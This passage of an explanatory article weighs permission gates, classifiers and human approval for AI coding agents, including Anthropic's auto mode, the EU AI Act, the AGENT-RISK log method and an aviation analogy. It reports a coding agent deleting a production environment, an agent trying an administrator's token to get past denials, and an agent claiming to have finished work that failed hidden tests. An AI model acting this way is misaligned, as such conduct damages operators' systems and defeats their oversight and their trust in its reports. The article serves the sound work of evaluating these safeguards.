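The article doesn't generally require anyone to approve each action in advance. It comes close only for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum when the law considers it disproportionate.

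A stop button that only ends the process would probably not satisfy the phrase "in a safe state" if it could leave the system halfway through a transfer or in the path of a fire engine. The article also requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, so a provider that relies on approval prompts should consider whether people read them. However, it sets no minimum for how many errors the overseers must catch.

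An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in the fields listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by the product legislation in Annex I, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Under the legal text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a system already on the market before its date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A coding agent that clears test records would probably not count as high-risk, so its operator would have to decide about approval without guidance from this law.

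### Whether every irreversible action needs a person

People who want a person to approve every irreversible action can cite an incident at Amazon Web Services. @IT describes an engineer there who used a coding agent, Kiro, to fix a minor bug in a tool for tracking cloud spending. Kiro had an operator's permissions and concluded that the best solution was to delete the production environment and rebuild it. The tool was down for 13 hours in one of the company's Chinese regions. If Kiro had needed approval, an engineer would surely have refused to let it delete the production environment to fix a minor bug.

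A person may also have information that no classifier receives. The developer might remember that a colleague moved the test database last week. Anthropic's study of agent use suggested that 0.8% of actions are irreversible. If an agent asked only before those, it would ask about eight times in a day of 1,000 actions, far fewer than the 50 prompts after which the testers caught almost nothing.

Anthropic does not advise users to leave every decision to the classifier. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using the feature in isolated environments. Anthropic also conceded that month that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. When it made auto mode the default in August, it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

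The opposing argument is that few people are that careful. Automated review caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, and it doesn't tire or make actions wait for a person. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the independent developer Willison (2026) accepts that it is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but notes that auto mode missed 11% of dangerous commands and wants outside confirmation of Anthropic's claims about planted instructions. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded against the same models with permission checks turned off, so the test is stronger evidence about the models' own resistance than about the classifier.

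The available evidence favours automated review for ordinary commands. It is much less clear for irreversible actions, because Anthropic's testers answered routine prompts with one dangerous command among them. The study didn't test people who received only eight questions a day, each stating what would be lost. Such questions might get far better answers, but even the fresh testers caught only 17% of the dangerous commands, so asking rarely may not be enough. An operator can check by occasionally planting harmless imitations of dangerous requests and counting how many the approvers refuse.

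Until that number is known, approval is a weak safeguard for the production database. Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. For the clean-up, that means giving the agent a password that works only on the test server, which protects the customers' records even if the developer approves everything.

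## Measuring what a gate prevents and what it costs

A password that works only on the test server needs little measurement, because a developer can verify in a minute that it doesn't open the production database. The effects of most other gates are harder to establish. To judge a gate, an operator needs six figures for the same set of tasks:

| Quantity | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Harm prevented | Harm without the gate minus harm with it |
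| Harm let through | Harm that still occurs with the gate in place |
| Harmless actions stopped | Share of harmless proposals that the gate blocks or holds |
| Tasks completed | Share of tasks finished safely, with and without the gate |
| Delay | Extra time per task, for the slowest cases as well as on average |
| Interruptions of people | Questions and forced stops per session or working day |

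A gate can do well on several of these and still be useless, for example if it blocks everything or refers every action to the developer. Lin and colleagues avoided part of this problem in their live test of DreamGuard by reporting safe endings and completed benign tasks together.

Harm prevented is the hardest to measure, because it requires a comparison with the same agent working without the gate. The number of blocked actions is a poor substitute. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a test of four coding agents, one agent tried several credentials, including an administrator's token from a backup file, to purge a calendar. The gate logged seven denials, but they prevented at most one purge.

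Altogether, the gate in that test denied requests in 5 of 90 steps. In 60 runs without a gate, agents crossed a forbidden boundary 4 times, which is consistent with a true rate of about 2% to 16%. In another 30 runs without a gate, they never crossed one. The gate probably stopped some real violations, but most runs would have been harmless without it.

An operator should also check independently whether the agent finished its tasks. One of the four agents sometimes claimed to have finished when its work passed fewer than half of the tests the researchers had hidden from it.

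### Why accuracy on single actions misleads

Anthropic's published error rates for auto mode, described earlier, were 0.4% of harmless calls blocked and 17% of overeager actions missed. Suppose that an agent makes 100,000 checked calls and that one in 1,000 is dangerous, which is an invented rate:

| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 dangerous calls | 83 | 17 |
| 99,900 harmless calls | about 400 | about 99,500 |

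The gate classifies 99.58% of these calls correctly. A gate that allowed every call would be correct on 99.9% of them and would prevent nothing. Accuracy is misleading here because dangerous calls are rare, and because a needlessly blocked download and a deleted production database each count as one error.

Only about 17% of the blocks are correct (83 of 483), and that share depends heavily on the invented rate of dangerous calls. If one call in 10,000 is dangerous, the gate still makes about 400 wrongful blocks but only 8 correct ones. The catch rate can also be much lower than 83%. On deliberately ambiguous requests, *Measuring the Permission Gate* found that auto mode missed 81.0% of dangerous actions. With that miss rate, the gate would block 19 of the 100 dangerous calls. An operator therefore has to estimate how common dangerous calls are, and how many of them are ambiguous, before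 using published error rates to predict harm.

A low error rate per call can also become a high one per session. If a session has 200 checked calls and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful block is

$$1-(1-0.004)^{200}\approx 0.55.$$

A stopping gate would cut short more than half of harmless sessions of this length. Auto mode is a retry gate, so a wrongful block in auto mode usually leads to only one retry, according to Anthropic.

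The errors are probably correlated, because a classifier that misjudges a harmless command once may well misjudge it again when the agent repeats it. If wrongful blocks always came in runs of four, the same 0.4% error rate would affect only about 18% of sessions, but each of those sessions would reach auto mode's limit of three consecutive denials and stop for the user. If the errors were independent, three wrongful blocks in a row would occur in only about one session in 80,000.

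Vorwerck takes the denials in about 10% of Gusto's sessions as evidence that the classifier is useful. That may be right, but independent false denials at the 0.4% rate would also affect about 10% of sessions if each had about 26 checked calls, even if no call was dangerous. Somebody would have to examine the denials to find out how many were correct.

Tests on single actions also don't measure what the agent does after a block. In the OSGuard experiment, a guardrail that classified about 80% of single actions correctly reduced damaging runs only from 17 to 15 out of 45. Running whole sessions with the new gate would measure this directly, but it takes many runs, and a trial on real work exposes users to any harmful actions the gate misses. It therefore makes sense to check first how much an operator can learn from existing logs.

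### AGENT-RISK: assessing a new gate from old logs

*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies how to assess a change to a gate before it takes effect. In the paper's setting, the existing gate lets every call run, and a second model, the monitor, gives each call a risk score. The operator has the logs and wants to know what a stricter gate would do.

Zhao and colleagues give a toy example of an episode with four calls, scored 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. A stopping gate with a threshold of 0.94 would allow the first two calls and end the episode at the third. Until then, the agent would have acted exactly as the log shows. The gate would therefore have prevented a harm at the fourth call, but would have acted too late to prevent one at the second. Once the operator decides how to count the unfinished task, which Zhao and colleagues count as a failure, the log determines the result.

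A retry gate would block the third call and let the agent continue. A coding agent might then check the database's address, give up, or try to delete the records another way. We can't tell from the log which it would have done, because the old gate never blocked anything.

Let $q_0$ be the share of episodes that the log already settles as harmful, either because the new gate would never have intervened or because the harm came before its first block. Let $m$ be the share that the log leaves open, and $p$ the probability that an open episode ends in harm. The harm rate under the new gate is then

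$$q = q_0 + m\,p.$$

The log gives $q_0$ and $m$. With a stopping gate, $p$ is zero unless stopping itself causes harm, for example by leaving a website in maintenance mode. With a retry gate, $p$ could be anything from 0 to 1, so the log shows only that $q$ lies between $q_0$ and $q_0+m$.

To estimate $p$, Zhao and colleagues rerun only the open episodes. Their system saves the state of the sandbox before each high-scoring call. They later restore that state, refuse the call and let the agent continue. They tested the method on a log of 7,200 episodes from an agent working at a command line, where harm meant breaking a declared policy. They fixed their predictions for two retry gates before they read the results of live runs:

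| Estimate of the share of episodes with harm | Gate 1 (first blocks in 14% of episodes) | Gate 2 (first blocks in 41%) |
|---|---|---|
| Log alone | 24.4–34.5% | 10.0–45.1% |
| Treat every refusal as the end of the episode | 24.4% | 10.0% |
| Skip the blocked calls and keep the rest of the log | 31.1% | 19.0% |
| Assume that the gate changes nothing | 34.5% | 34.5% |
| Rerun the open episodes from saved states | 27.9% | 15.8% |
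| Live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |

The reruns predicted live harm to within 1.5 percentage points, the margin the researchers had set in advance. None of the simpler estimates came as close. In all four tests of retry gates, live harm was higher than predicted by less than one percentage point, so reruns may slightly underestimate harm.

For gate 2, the log's upper limit exceeds the harm rate without any gate, because an agent that would have finished harmlessly might respond to a refusal by doing something harmful.

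The results for gate 1 imply that nearly all the open episodes ended in harm when no gate intervened, so its blocks were mostly warranted. But when the agent could try again after a block, between a third and a little under half of those episodes still ended in harm.

The researchers' approval rule required 95% confidence both that the harm rate was at most 25% and that the agent completed at least 37% of its tasks. The log alone did not provide enough evidence to decide on either gate. With the reruns, the researchers could approve gate 2 and decline gate 1, and the live runs led to the same decisions. If they had treated every refusal as the end of the episode, they would have approved gate 1, whose harm rate in the live runs was 28.8%.

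The reruns used half as many agent calls as a live test large enough to reach both decisions reliably. This comparison favours the reruns somewhat, because Zhao and colleagues worked out the size of the live test afterwards and didn't count the calls that produced the log. Operators can expect to save calls if they already have such a log, with saved states, but may not save any if they have to collect it first.

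The saving comes from concentrating new runs on the episodes whose outcome is unknown. Suppose that the operator allows a harm rate of up to $q^*$, and that restoring a saved state changes the probability of any outcome by at most $\gamma$. Zhao and colleagues show that a test which wrongly approves an unsafe gate with probability at most $\alpha$, and wrongly fails to approve this one with probability at most $\beta$, needs on average at least

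$$\frac{\mathrm{kl}(1-\beta,\alpha)}{\mathrm{kl}(p,\bar p)} \text{ reruns}, \qquad \bar p = p+\frac{q^*-q}{m}-\gamma,$$

where $\mathrm{kl}(a,b)=a\ln\frac{a}{b}+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}$ measures how easily one can tell two rates apart. With gate 2's predicted harm rate, a limit of 25%, $\alpha=0.05$ and $\beta=0.1$, the minimum is about 15 reruns if restoration is perfect. A live test that doesn't use the log needs at least 95 episodes. If restoration may be off by ten percentage points, the minimum rises to about 35 reruns, and if it may be off by more than 26, no number of reruns is enough. These are theoretical minimums for the harm limit alone, and they treat the log's shares as exact.

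Restoration must therefore be accurate, but the experiments checked only the restored files. For the delete command, a saved state would have to include the database and anything else the agent could reach.

Even for a stopping gate, an operator can't tell whether the gate would have acted in time if the log records that an episode involved harm but not when. Using 300 episodes with the harm recorded at each step, Zhao and colleagues could certify that harm under a stopping gate was at most 6.4%. Without the timing, the lowest limit they could certify was 15.9%. On a second log, the limit rose from 5.1% to 11.1%. Collecting more episodes without the timing would not solve the problem, so operators have to start recording it before they need it.

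Longer sessions give a gate more chances to intervene, so old logs are less informative about retry gates. In a log of 600 episodes, the share in which a retry gate would never have intervened fell from 77% to 57% as the episodes grew to 40 steps. At that length, based on the log alone, the retry gate's harm rate could be anywhere from 4.3% to 47.3%. The estimates for a stopping gate stayed between 4.3% and 6.7%.

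All of this assumes that nothing else changes and that the agent behaves as before until the gate first intervenes. When the researchers announced a gate in the agent's prompt, 181 of 400 live episodes ended in an abort, more than predicted from the logs. An operator who plans to tell the agent about the gate should therefore test the gate with the announcement in the prompt. The agents came from a single family of open-weight models and were not trying to evade oversight. An agent that was trying to do so might respond quite differently to a refusal, and the reruns are meant to measure that response.

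### Auto GCAS and the pilot's off switch

A measured harm rate applies only while the gate is on. The US Air Force faced this problem when developing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which pilots can switch off. The system takes control of a fighter aircraft that is about to hit the ground, for instance because the pilot is disoriented or unconscious, and returns control once the danger has passed.

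*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists the system's design principles in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last even though it is the system's purpose. According to the FAA VAIL project's *GCAS introduction*, the system does nothing if either the danger or the safety benefit of acting is uncertain.

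To find out how late the system should act, test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. The developers used these flights to derive a "nuisance budget", the time between when a pilot stops regarding an automatic recovery as a nuisance and the last moment when the aircraft's hardest recovery would still clear the ground. As a hypothetical example, if pilots stopped regarding a recovery as a nuisance two seconds before that last moment, the system would have two seconds to act.

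Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. As soon as the path touches the terrain profile, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity, according to Air Force Reserve Command. Two arrows on the pilot's display move toward each other as that moment approaches, so the recovery doesn't surprise the pilot.

In tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. It entered service on F-16s in 2014 and had saved 10 aircraft and 11 pilots by July 2020, according to Wetsig's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* had earlier forecast that it would save 14 aircraft and 10 people over the F-16's remaining life. The FAA VAIL project reports that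 the F-16 had no such ground-collision accidents in the first eight years after installation. The Air Force is still expanding and upgrading the system, according to Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

This is strong evidence that a gate can act very late and still work, but weaker evidence that the order of priorities made the difference, because the record includes no comparison with a version that intervened earlier. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, who trusted Auto GCAS mainly because it avoided false alarms. But test pilots may not be typical, and interviews can't show how many pilots would have switched off a system that interrupted them more. Pilots may also trust Auto GCAS too much and fly more aggressively because they expect it to help.

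In *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) propose a similar system for light civil aircraft and say that regulators must limit both unsafe behaviour and nuisance activations. An experimental version caused few nuisance activations in 61.3 hours of flight, but a dangerous fault that occurred once in 1,000 hours would probably not have appeared in a test that short.

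A coding agent's gate can copy the cockpit system's timing by letting the agent read the settings, plan the clean-up and write the delete command, and intervening only when the agent tries to run it. But the rule of doing nothing when unsure is a poor fit for an unattended coding agent, because there is no trained pilot in control, as there usually is in a cockpit. If the gate does nothing, the delete command runs, whichever database the address points to.

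### Strict gates and the users who switch them off

Anthropic has changed how often Claude Code's gate interrupts by default. In March 2026, it called the original permission prompts "purposefully conservative", and in August it made auto mode the default instead.

Supporters of a strict default argue that many users keep the default settings, so a lenient default exposes people who never chose the risk. They expect relatively few users to switch the gate off, and expect those who do to mostly know what they are doing, for instance because they work in an isolated container with nothing valuable in it. Supporters of gates that rarely interrupt expect many users to disable a strict gate out of approval fatigue, including on systems where it matters. If that happens, a gate that interrupts less would prevent more harm because users leave it on, even though it misses more harmful actions.

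Let $u$ be the share of dangerous actions that occur while the gate is off, and $d$ the share of the rest that it catches. The gate then catches $(1-u)d$ of all dangerous actions. If a lenient gate catches 83% and nobody switches it off, a strict gate that catches everything while it is on catches more only if its $u$ is below 17%. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks off. If dangerous actions were spread evenly over all the sessions, a perfect gate would have caught 75% of them.

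This comparison depends on $u$ and on the share of dangerous actions the lenient gate catches, both of which are uncertain. The value of $u$ could be well below a quarter if users mostly disable the checks where little can go wrong, or above a quarter if they disable them on their longest and most ambitious tasks. If the lenient gate catches only 19%, as auto mode did on ambiguous requests, a perfect strict gate catches more even when users switch it off for 80% of dangerous actions. But strict gates that rely on people are far from perfect. If approvers catch 13.6% of the dangerous actions they see, as in Anthropic's experiment, and a quarter of dangerous actions bypass them, the gate catches about 10% overall.

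Usage data supports the prediction that many users will get around a strict gate. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had either bypassed permission checks or told the tool not to ask again about a shell command. The share of users with their own rules for allowing shell commands was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow any Python or Node command.

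There is less evidence about whether users leave a lenient gate on. Staff at Anthropic told Willison that almost everyone at the company uses auto mode, but they may be unusually willing to use their own product. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as under the old default. Business users who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more pull requests, though people who chose it may have been more productive already. None of these figures shows whether fewer people switch off all checks when auto mode is the default. Anthropic could find out by randomly assigning new users to either default and counting how many in each group switch off all checks.

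Some users make a lenient gate stricter. An engineer at Nuro switches back to manual approval when the agent reviews a colleague's code, and a manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Careful users can therefore add checks to a lenient default, but they have to know where the checks are needed.

Anthropic has also added a strict rule to auto mode that the classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks. To do this, a user has to run the command personally or leave auto mode. The rule protects people who approve requests without reading them, but it also gives users a reason to switch off the gate. If someone turns off all permission checks for one upload and forgets to turn them back on, the next delete command will run unchecked. The one-time override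 in Codex's Auto-review avoids this problem because it leaves the gate on.

To compare defaults, an operator should include sessions with the gate off when counting the harm let through. If a quarter of dangerous deletions occur in those sessions, and the gate catches 99% of the dangerous deletions it checks, about 26% of all dangerous deletions still go through.
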